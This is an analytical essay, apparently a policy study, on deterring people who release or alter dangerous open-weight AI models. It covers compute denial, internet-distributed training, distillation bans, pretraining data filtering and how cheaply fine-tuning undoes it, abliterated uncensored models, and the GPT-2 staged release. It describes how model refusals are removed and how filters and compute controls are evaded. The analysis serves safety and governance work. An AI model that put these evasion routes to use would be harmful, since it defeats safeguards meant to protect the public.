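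The operation did change some minds. One operator wrote the day after the first seizures that his illegal income was "risky and unsustainable", and two put their software up for sale. A few forum posts showed more fear of arrest than researchers had found five years earlier. According to *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, the fake sites worked mainly by making customers wonder whether the next booter was also a police trap.

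Closing drug markets had an equally temporary effect. In November 2014 police from 17 countries arrested 17 people and closed several markets in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, used counts of customer reviews to estimate sales on five large markets, three of which the police closed, for 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it. Sales fell for nine weeks, even on the two markets the police had not touched, and then rose well past their earlier level. Prices hardly changed. Only 8% of the dealers who had sold solely on the closed markets reappeared on the other two within 12 weeks under a recognisable name, though some may have returned under new ones. The records were patchy, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

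### Releasing without selling

Booters and drug dealers need customers, payments and a working website, and each gives the police a target. When PayPal closed accounts connected with booters, for example, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had been paying that way switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. A person who gives a model away has no income to cut off. A booter also has to keep running to do harm, so taking it offline for ten weeks reduces attacks for those ten weeks. A published model stays available even if its author never logs in again.

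The closest parallel is probably the "warez" scene, a network of groups that remove copy protection from software, games and films and compete for prestige by releasing them first. In December 2001 American authorities and their partners raided these groups in Operation Buccaneer. *Order in the Warez Scene* reports that groups were distributing again within a week, one with the message "We're Back". The groups also kept track of which had paused and which would continue "taking extreme precautions". A 2014 study by Décary-Hétu, which he and Giommoni summarise, found no significant change in the number of active groups or files released after several large international operations against the scene.

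Every large police operation against booters and drug markets achieved more than that. The groups had no profits to protect, and any pause was too short to show up in the figures. Still, pirates and committed releasers differ in how many releases it takes to cause harm. Jailing a tenth of the pirates would barely affect the supply of films, but if only ten people could publish a particular dangerous model, catching one of them beforehand would matter.

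The adverts may carry over better than the arrests, because they reached people nobody had identified. A hobbyist who doesn't know that a new law covers altered models might well stop after reading a warning on the upload page. But Llamanon, who used a false name and a torrent to get around Meta's rules, presumably knew the upload was forbidden.

A French law threatened people who downloaded pirated files with penalties after repeated warnings. According to Copyright Evidence's *Arnold, Darmon, Dejean and Penard (2014)*, a summary of a survey of French internet users, the law had no substantial deterrent effect. People who knew more about the law and the alternatives moved from file-sharing networks that the authorities monitored to unmonitored channels. If releasers did the same, heavier monitoring of Hugging Face would push the most determined of them to torrents and private servers, where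 they would be harder to identify.

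## Denying releasers the means to train

Someone who uploads a single file under a false name is hard to find, but training a strong model is harder to hide because it takes months of work on expensive machines. Those machines usually belong to a company with an address, a bank account and lawyers, so a government may be able to deter the company even if it can't deter the releaser.

Replicators need computing power, training text and skilled people, and many also want a stronger model to learn from. The table shows who controls each. The last column is a judgement, because there seems to be no public record of a government penalising anyone for helping volunteers train a model.

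| What a replicator needs | Who controls it | Would a threatened cost change what they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Rented or donated computing | Cloud companies and public supercomputer centres | Probably: they are easy to find and gain little from the release |
| Computing pooled over the internet | Dozens or hundreds of separate owners | Partly: many join for payment, but some are hard to identify |
| Training text | Nobody, once someone has published it | No |
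| Skill | The volunteers, and the companies that hire them | Hardly, though good jobs have drawn people away |
| Answers from a stronger closed model | The company that sells access to it | It already has its own reasons to refuse |

Text is the easiest training input to get. EleutherAI lost about four weeks because it had no ready-made collection, but a group starting today can download several. Skill is scarcer, as EleutherAI found when companies hired its members away.

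### How much computing volunteers lack

EleutherAI's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, took roughly 7 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. The table compares it with three company models and gives the time each would take to train on the 96 processors that CoreWeave lent the group, at the speed those processors reached in 2022.

| Model | Operations | Time on EleutherAI's 96 processors |
|---|---|---|
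| GPT-NeoX-20B | 7 × 10²² | 2.5 months |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 16 years |
| GPT-5 (a speculative estimate) | 6 × 10²⁵ | 180 years |

Newer processors are several times faster, so the same job would take less time today, but the shortfall has grown. To match GPT-3 in 2022, EleutherAI needed about four times more computing than it had. To match GPT-5 now, a group with the same resources would need about 900 times more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the recent growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year.

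As methods improve, replicators can match a withheld model's ability with less computing than the original used. A shortage of chips therefore delays them for a time that depends on how fast methods improve.

### Donors have more to lose than volunteers

EleutherAI got its chips from Google's programme for researchers and from CoreWeave, which wanted publicity and a model to offer its customers. CoreWeave's 96 processors ran for 1,830 hours, or about 176,000 processor-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per processor-hour, CoreWeave's gift was worth about $350,000.

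In the release condition, a compute donor like CoreWeave has a small V (the value it gets from the release) and a high p (its chance of being penalized), because its contracts, invoices and registered office make it easy to trace. If the publicity is worth $500,000 to the company and the penalty for supplying a banned run is $5 million, it should refuse once it thinks the chance of being penalized is above 10%. The volunteers might accept a much higher chance.

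Suppliers in other trades have given in to less pressure. The owner of HackForums banned adverts for booters after one phone call from an FBI agent. But he could read the adverts, while a cloud company that rents a customer a thousand processors doesn't know what they are for unless it asks.

Governments have been among the most generous donors of computing time. France, Germany and the United States have all given time on publicly funded machines to groups that publish models. A government that joined an international limit could make compliance a condition of such grants without passing a law, but one that did not join could offer volunteers similar machines.

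Threatening suppliers can also hurt lawful projects. A company that earns nothing from volunteers has little reason to check which of them are following the rules, so it may turn them all away, including people who only want to adapt a small model to a neglected language.

### Checking who rents the chips

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check their foreign customers, much as banks have to. According to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, a company would have to verify the identity of each foreign person who opened an account. It would also have to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. Under the definition of knowledge quoted in Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised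 to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a company could not avoid the duty by deliberately not asking.

There seems to be no record that the proposal has become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists it as not yet enacted, based on a copy of the document from March 2025. The proposal drew its authority from two presidential orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of them, the 2023 order that called for reports on AI training.

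Even if it were in force, the rule would miss many committed releasers. It would not require reports on American volunteers who rented chips at home, and foreign volunteers could use a cloud company in their own country. A rule meant for replicators would have to cover domestic customers too, and every country with large cloud companies would need a similar rule. Companies would also have to compare their records, or a replicator could split one large order among several companies.

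### Training over the internet

Splitting an order used to be impractical because the chips in a training run have to exchange updates many times a second, as *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, explains. The links between them run at hundreds of gigabits a second, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on internet training. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits a second, several thousand times slower. At that speed, Epoch AI calculates, training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 by ordinary methods would take 5,000 years. That is why large data centres, which are easy to detect and owned by few companies, are "an attractive lever for AI governance", in the words of *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

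The main way around the slow connection is to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains a full copy of the model alone on a different share of the text for up to 500 steps. Participants then send one another the total change in their weights, average the changes, update their copies and start again. This makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing, and a run with 10,000 participants might need six times as much computing as a run in a single data centre.

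Participants can also compress the updates they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant trained for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096. Each change took two bits for its rounded value and 12 for its position, so a participant sent 64 × 14 bits per block instead of 4,096 × 32, about 146 times less. For a model with 72 billion weights, that cuts an update from 288 gigabytes to about two. Participants saved the changes they left out and carried most of them over to the next round.

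The start-up Pluralis Research splits the model across machines, so that home graphics cards can help train it. Its Pluralis-8B run lasted 40 days and drew 330 contributors, most of them using consumer cards. No participant ever has the complete weights. *Agora* presents this as a way for contributors to keep the model's value within their network, which is close to the opposite of what a committed releaser wants.

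The table lists the main documented runs. The operation counts assume six operations per weight per token of training text, a common rule of thumb.

| Model | Organiser | Weights | Tokens of text | Approximate operations | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience 40B | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
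| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | Anyone with a suitable graphics card |

Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, was trained with more computing than GPT-3, which OpenAI had described almost six years earlier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing. Meta's Llama 2 70B, published in July 2023, scored 65.6% and did better than Covenant-72B on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues, who built Covenant-72B, acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled, but *ImportAI 449* (2026) similarly described it as a model that people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024.

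The run's organisers let anyone join, but they still relied on suppliers that a government could find. Few hobbyists own eight B200 processors. Import AI reports about 20 participants, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports more than 70, perhaps including people who joined briefly. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, so many presumably cared about profit. They all exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage, so pressure on Cloudflare would have interrupted the run, although they could probably have moved to another storage service.

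The network also depended on a few skilled people. According to BlockEden.xyz, the team behind Covenant-72B had left Bittensor by late April, and the network was planning a trillion-weight model without them. There seems to be no record of that model's completion. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 10-billion-weight model that the same part of the network has since produced. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports a larger run on another part of Bittensor, but the site covers the network for its enthusiasts, so the claim needs an independent check.

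### How far pooled computing could go

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used for the largest company models. The computing used in internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If that rate continued and the computing used for company models kept growing fivefold a year, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

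Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, because somebody has to own all those chips. It looked for the most computing power that separate owners have ever pooled. Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers for protein research, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 100 days of training would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times what Kimi K2.5 took. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

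Folding@home is a better guide than bitcoin mining to how much computing power committed releasers could gather, since people mine bitcoin for money. Even an estimate based on Folding@home may be too high, because its volunteers were helping medical research that hardly anyone opposed. Fewer people would probably lend a computer to a project that broke an international agreement.

A training run the size of Folding@home's peak would never appear in a count of large data centres. Epoch AI concludes that governments relying on such counts can't control models small enough to be trained on networks of computers connected over the internet. A limit that applied only to larger models would avoid the problem for a few years, until the networks could train those too.

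### Distillation and the Ajax bans

Replicators can save computing power by copying abilities from a stronger model. In distillation, a developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains a weaker one on its answers. Early makers of open-weight models did this with ChatGPT. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole* discusses reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data through distillation.

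The company that runs the stronger model can close the accounts of people it catches using its answers to train their own. Felix Kjellberg, the YouTuber known as PewDiePie, says OpenAI did this to him twice in 2026. He was building Ajax, an uncensored assistant meant to run on home computers, and wanted to "distill just a little bit" from an OpenAI model. OpenAI restored his account after an appeal, then closed it again when he went back to generating training data. The Free Press Journal's *PewDiePie Says OpenAI Banned Him Twice While He Built Ajax* notes that OpenAI's consumer terms forbid people to extract answers by program and use them to build competing models.

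According to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, OpenAI cited distillation as the reason for one ban but gave no examples, in an email that PewDiePie showed in a video. "How did they even know?" he asked. He had evidently not expected OpenAI to catch him, and the first ban didn't stop him from trying again, perhaps because the appeal had limited its consequences.

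He unveiled Ajax anyway, around the start of October. He had built it on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and removed its refusals with a tool called Heretic, neither of which OpenAI controlled. He had already published Odysseus, the software Ajax works in, under a free licence. Ajax was not yet available to download on 2 October, and there seems to be no confirmed report of its release since.

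The risk of legal liability shaped Kjellberg's model, Ajax, more than the loss of an account did. On his lawyer's advice, he described Ajax as "not designed to provide dangerous actionable instructions", and he says he kept it from helping people harm themselves or others. Legal risk may have mattered more to him because he publishes under a famous name and has a fortune to lose.

Account bans also become less effective as open-weight models improve. Anyone can distil from a strong open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no company can cut off a copy running on someone else's machine. Banning someone from a closed model only denies them abilities that open models don't yet have.

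### Where denial stops

Prime Intellect, which organised INTELLECT-1, went on to improve models that other companies had published. For INTELLECT-2, it started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, had more than 800 machines work through problems, and trained the model on the results. This works better over the internet than training from scratch, because most of the machines only produce answers and can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect trained the later INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

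A modifier needs far less computing than a replicator. Covenant-72B's developers turned it into a chat model by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the text used to create it. Removing a model's refusals usually takes less than that. A cloud company would have to inspect short, ordinary jobs from thousands of customers to catch modifiers, and it would still miss anyone altering a small model at home. Denying chips does not affect redistributors, because they do not train models.

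Cloud companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights themselves. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo under a licence that lets people alter and redistribute it, though large companies that sell access to models need a separate deal. International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026) explains that Amazon expects the free model to bring customers to its chips and cloud service. Rules on checking customers would rely on Amazon to keep chips away from replicators, yet Amazon has given modifiers a much stronger model than any volunteer group has trained.

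If an international agreement stopped such releases, people could keep modifying Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but those models would fall further behind each year. Denying chips to replicators would then matter much more, because nobody else would be publishing replacements. Without such an agreement, a volunteer group that can't get chips can wait a few months and download a better model than it could have trained.

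## Limiting what released weights can do and how far they spread

Rationing chips does not stop a volunteer who downloads a company's model and alters it. The company can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model before publishing it, and the websites that distribute models can make altered copies harder to find. Both measures are deterrence by denial. The release still happens but achieves less, and neither measure requires identifying who released the altered model.

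### Leaving dangerous text out of training

Developers usually add safeguards late, by training a nearly finished model to refuse certain requests. The model still contains the knowledge needed to answer them, so anyone who removes the refusals can get at it. Data filtering starts earlier, when the developer deletes text about a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns the subject.

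The best-known test of this idea came from EleutherAI, working with AISI. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Stella Biderman had the original idea. CoreWeave, which had supplied the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B, donated processors for developing the filter.

The team trained one model on all the text. For the others, it removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A program checked every document against a list of terms such as "pathogen" and passed those containing fewer than two, which made up more than 90%. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled documents, determined which of the rest to remove. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had flagged, about 8% of those in the main training phase.

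The two-stage version of the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 processors, which would cost around $11,500 at $4 per processor-hour.

To measure what the models had learned, the team used a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could guess. In a harder version, where a model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

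The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles also left the filtered models unchanged, but it quickly undid a safeguard that the team had added to a finished model. Hobbyists, who often retrain models for innocent reasons, could remove that kind of safeguard by accident.

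### How much protection that is

The 305 million tokens are about one 1,800th of the text used to train each model. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much and that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They think the real obstacle is finding good text to train on. They expect text on truly dangerous subjects to be harder to put together than the public test and its companion datasets, which cost more than $200,000 to make.

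A filtered model can also use information it never learned. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered one did. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a passage could read it without a model's help. That is fair, although a model might still explain a passage the reader could not follow. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a finished model processes a dangerous subject, stopped the filtered models from answering well from supplied passages. None of the defences held when the testers combined further training with supplied passages.

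The experiment was also limited because its models were weaker than other public models of their size, and a multiple-choice test of related facts gives little evidence about whether anyone could make a weapon. The team also tried adding false information about the subject to the training text, but this brought no clear improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

Experiments in 2026 suggested that filtering is more effective but less durable than it had seemed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much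 computing. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Alibaba's largest Qwen model has over 1,300 times as many weights as the largest one tested.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models that biologists use to study proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained such models without any proteins from viruses. The larger the model, the more its performance on viral proteins suffered, while its performance on other proteins hardly changed. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. They estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text and the skill to use it.

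Computing costs therefore protect a filtered model very little. The protection comes from the text being hard to get, and it could disappear for everyone if one person compiled and published a good collection. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but held back the documents they had filtered out.

Researchers also disagree about why the filtered models were slow to relearn. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the missing knowledge may not be the reason, so a developer can't treat a successful filter as proof that a model will resist tampering.

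Filtering training data is better suited to limiting a model's dangerous abilities in biology than in hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that it may be hard to limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one, and gives attacking and defending computer systems as an example. A model trained without examples of software vulnerabilities would be bad at repairing them. The hacking abilities that Anthropic's researchers found in GLM-5.3 are thus among the hardest to filter out.

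### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. One approach is to simulate tampering during training and adjust the weights until the tampering has little effect. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the aim is to make removing a safeguard about as much work as retraining the model.

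Nobody has come close to that reliably. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests found it made models less fluent and worse at other tasks. The framework also describes early work on encrypting the weights so that a model would run, or accept changes, only after an authorised decryption step, but nobody has shown this working on a model near the frontier.

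### What a filter leaves for the modifier

One advantage of filtering over legal threats is that it takes little away from most people who make uncensored models. Heretic could remove the refusals from a filtered model as easily as from any other. The resulting model would write Hartford's murder novels and answer any question its user asked, but it would know little about biological weapons. A modifier who cares about novels or privacy therefore has little reason to get angry or to spend money on undoing the filtering.

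Weidmann objected that a few companies decide what everyone else may have, and one variant of filtering would make that worse. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights during training. The developer can then remove those weights from the public version and keep the full model for trusted users, which is the kind of unequal access that Weidmann and Howard fear.

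Filtering also does little to change a model's tone. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for removing precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not for tendencies such as abusive language, which need no special facts. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR, in the report carried by Michigan Public, that he worries more about how cheerfully altered models can encourage someone who is planning violence. Filtering out biology would not prevent that encouragement.

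### Who has to choose it

A group founded to make models public thus produced one of the strongest known safeguards for public models. But the method protects only models whose developers choose to use it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers have begun to use such techniques. OpenAI, for example, applied some of them to its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that versions it had deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. Safeguards are still hard to test reliably, according to the safety report, so nobody knows how well they would withstand real attackers.

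A replicator who regards filtering as censorship can train on unfiltered data. If the resulting model were as capable as the filtered ones, anyone who wanted the filtered-out knowledge would use that model instead. Older unfiltered models also remain available, so filtering protects the public only to the extent that newer models would have been more dangerous without it.

Still, a rule requiring companies to filter training text would be easier to enforce than a ban on altering models. Nearly all strong open-weight models come from a small number of companies, mostly Chinese, and altered versions of those models begin without whatever the companies left out. Governments would have to agree to regulate perhaps a dozen developers instead of hundreds of hobbyists. They would also need a way to check the training text, which companies rarely publish.

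### Where altered models are kept

Someone who publishes weights needs a place to host very large files. A thousand downloads of a 2.4-terabyte model create 2.4 petabytes of traffic, which somebody has to pay for. Hugging Face hosts public models without charging the uploader. Each model has a page with its files, a description and a licence, and popular programs can fetch a model from the site by name. This convenience is much of the reason the site dominates. Nvidia's chief executive said the site had more than 3 million models and 18 million users (Huang 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

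Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027. Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run models, so it has little commercial reason to make Hugging Face host fewer models. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Their reported questions are about competition, but Nvidia wants the merger approved, so it has reason to listen if the government also asks about safety.

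Counts of altered models on Hugging Face have risen quickly, though they don't all measure the same thing. Several cover "abliterated" models, whose makers have edited the weights so that the models stop refusing requests.

| Period | Number on Hugging Face | What the count includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Abliterated models | NPR |
| 2025 | 8,608 | Text models whose names, tags or descriptions match a broad list of words, including "uncensored" and "roleplay" | Sokhansanj |
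| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models | NPR |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Stokel-Walker |

The tenfold rise between 2024 and May 2026 is the fairest comparison. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that the work once needed a senior data scientist but that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. Even so, 6,500 models are only about 0.2% of everything on the site. Many are also effectively duplicates, because people often upload the same model in several compressed sizes.

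The 2025 figure comes from Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which has not been peer reviewed. He also tested a selection of the models with requests such as election disinformation and help with crimes. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of the requests and modified ones with 74.1% on average. Some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as versions with 70 billion, so a modifier doesn't need a powerful computer to produce a compliant model, though a smaller model is still less capable.

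His download figures matter more for limiting spread. The top 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of all downloads of these models. Hugging Face may count the same person many times, but the pattern suggests that most users get altered models from a few familiar uploaders. A host could cut the supply sharply by acting against a small share of accounts, at least until users found other uploaders.

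### What the host removes

Hugging Face has shown little sign of wanting to do that. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks in November 2026, but many altered models remained. He questions how the site applies its own content policy to uncensored models. A model's lack of refusals does not seem to be enough to get it taken down.

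A rule against models built for harm would miss most altered models, because an uncensored model usually has no particular purpose. A novelist, a security tester and a fraudster can all use the same file. Schwartz and Hunter both mention legitimate uses, such as simulating attacks to prepare for them.

When a host does remove a model, the uploader or anyone else with a copy can post it again under a new name, on another site or as a torrent. Heretic had already set up a copy of its code on a German site. Some users don't need a copy, because in September 2026 a start-up began selling browser access to altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Its co-founder said the service was meant to help defenders act quickly, but it did not yet have strong identity checks.

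Such a service lets people use large altered models that they could not run at home. It is also much easier to regulate than a file, because it has owners and customers, and the owners can refuse requests or close accounts.

### What happened when Britain blocked pirate sites

Nobody seems to have measured what happens to users when a host removes altered models. The closest evidence comes from copyright piracy, where courts have ordered internet providers to block pirate sites that users could still reach by getting around the block.

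Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied British internet users before and after three such orders. In 2012 providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, and users visited other pirate sites more often instead of turning to legal services. They also more often visited sites offering VPNs, which get around a block by hiding from the internet provider which websites a customer visits. Providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. After these larger waves, affected users pirated less and used paid legal services more. Use of those services rose by 7% to 12% after the 2014 wave.

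A determined user could have got around any of the blocks. They seem to have worked when they covered so many sites at once that finding another was a nuisance, and an easy legal alternative was available. Removing altered models only from Hugging Face would be like the 2012 block if other convenient sites had the same files. Removing them from the main hosting sites in the same week, and from search results, would be more like the later blocks.

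Models that refuse less, such as Hermes 4, are already an alternative to uncensored models. Without them, more people would probably put up with the nuisance of using uncensored ones.

The comparison with piracy is also weakened by how people use what they download. People who pirate films want new ones every week, so a block keeps getting in their way, but a person who has downloaded a model can use it for years without returning to the site. A host therefore has to act soon after an upload, before most of the people who want the model have it. Blocking has a more lasting effect on people who always want the newest version.

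### Casual users and determined ones

Suppose 10,000 people want to download an altered model, and ten of them are seriously planning to harm others with it. If removing it from the main sites turns away 80% of the casual users and none of the ten, about 2,000 people still get the model, including all ten.

Whether that is a success depends on the harm. Fraud, harassment and encouragement to violence can involve people who would not have gone to much trouble to find a model, so reducing casual access should reduce these harms. It would do very little to stop a skilled group that wanted help with a biological weapon, because the group would need only one copy. A government worried about that danger would gain more from filtering, provided no equally capable unfiltered model was public.

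Limiting spread can also discourage some releasers, if they value a release for the number of people it reaches. If a release that reaches its full audience is worth $10,000 to its author, leaving aside benefits such as reputation, an author who has used one false name for years and faces an expected penalty of $4,500 would no longer find it worthwhile once blocking cut the audience by more than 55%. For an anonymous author with an expected penalty of $500, blocking would have to cut the audience by more than 95%. Someone who cares only that the model is publicly available somewhere would upload it anyway.

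## How one developer was persuaded not to release, and another pair was not

Unlike penalties, chip shortages and filtered training data, argument can change a releaser's beliefs. The best-documented example of this seems to be Connor Leahy, who later co-founded EleutherAI. In June 2019, while a student, he announced that he would publish a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, and a week later he decided not to. Two students at another university published their own copy that August.

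### OpenAI's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. It could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs, which amazed people outside the field. OpenAI published only a version with 124 million weights and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce false news, spam and posts from fake accounts. The company called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a copy, and hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss the implications.

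OpenAI then published larger versions in stages, with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and all 1.5 billion in November, so that it could see how people used each version before deciding on the next. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6 month follow up* (2019), the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it knew of no full-sized copy in public. Hugging Face had decided not to publish a large version, as had the makers of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

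OpenAI also had some evidence that its worry was reasonable. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped choose which of the model's articles the readers saw. Software that detects such text was right a little over 90% of the time, and OpenAI thought it would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time. If a model writes 100 of every 100,000 posts on a website, a detector that is right 95% of the time catches 95 of them but also flags about 5,000 posts by real people.

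Many people on Twitter and in the press thought OpenAI was after publicity, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. In the magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that secrecy makes sense only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that safety did not require it for this model. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that wider access to AI is not good in itself, and that what people use AI for matters more as it becomes more powerful.

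Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, was undecided about whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2, although he later became a firm advocate of publishing models. He estimated that copying it would take about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps twice that with mistakes, so he expected OpenAI's decision to delay copies by at least a couple of months. He valued the delay because security researchers normally give people time to prepare before publishing the details of a flaw. But he thought a foreign government trying to sway an election could easily afford $100,000, while small groups trying to counter its propaganda might not.

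### A copy trained on free chips

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy describes himself as a computer science undergraduate in Munich with no funding beyond his parents' support. He had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. His chips came from the Google programme that later helped EleutherAI, and the staff usually gave him more when he said he needed them. He believed the resulting cluster was more powerful than OpenAI's, and he trained his copy of GPT-2 on it for about a week. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project, with most of the money going to collecting the text and testing his code.

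On 6 June he published the code and promised the model for 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had already published a smaller model, which was still slightly larger than any version of GPT-2 OpenAI had released by then. He defended his plan in a separate essay of about 11,000 words, arguing among other things that the technology might help people deal with misinformation online. He asked readers for arguments that could prove him wrong, and later said he had read every comment, email and message. Many, perhaps most, supported him.

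OpenAI contacted Leahy almost at once, and he talked for an hour with three of its staff, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. He learned that the company had debated its decision more than the announcement suggested. Clark told him about the model's possible dangers and about how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy found the conversation friendly and reassuring but still wasn't convinced that he should withhold the model.

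He then talked with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. This conversation changed his plan, and on 13 June, a week after his first essay, Leahy published another saying that he would keep the model private.

### The argument about precedent

Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he was persuaded by an argument about later models. Someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and researchers need to have accepted safety norms before then. They are under constant pressure to hurry, because careers and market share can depend on publishing first. If people ridicule or overtake anyone who delays a release for safety, fewer researchers will delay, and everyone's precautions will get worse. So researchers should respect one another's safety concerns, even those that later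 prove mistaken.

If this is right, publishing a harmless copy can still do damage. A student would have overridden OpenAI's first attempt at caution in less than five months, and the next company would have had less reason to be cautious. The argument applies even if somebody else would publish anyway, because an upload that changes nothing else still adds another example of someone ignoring a safety concern.

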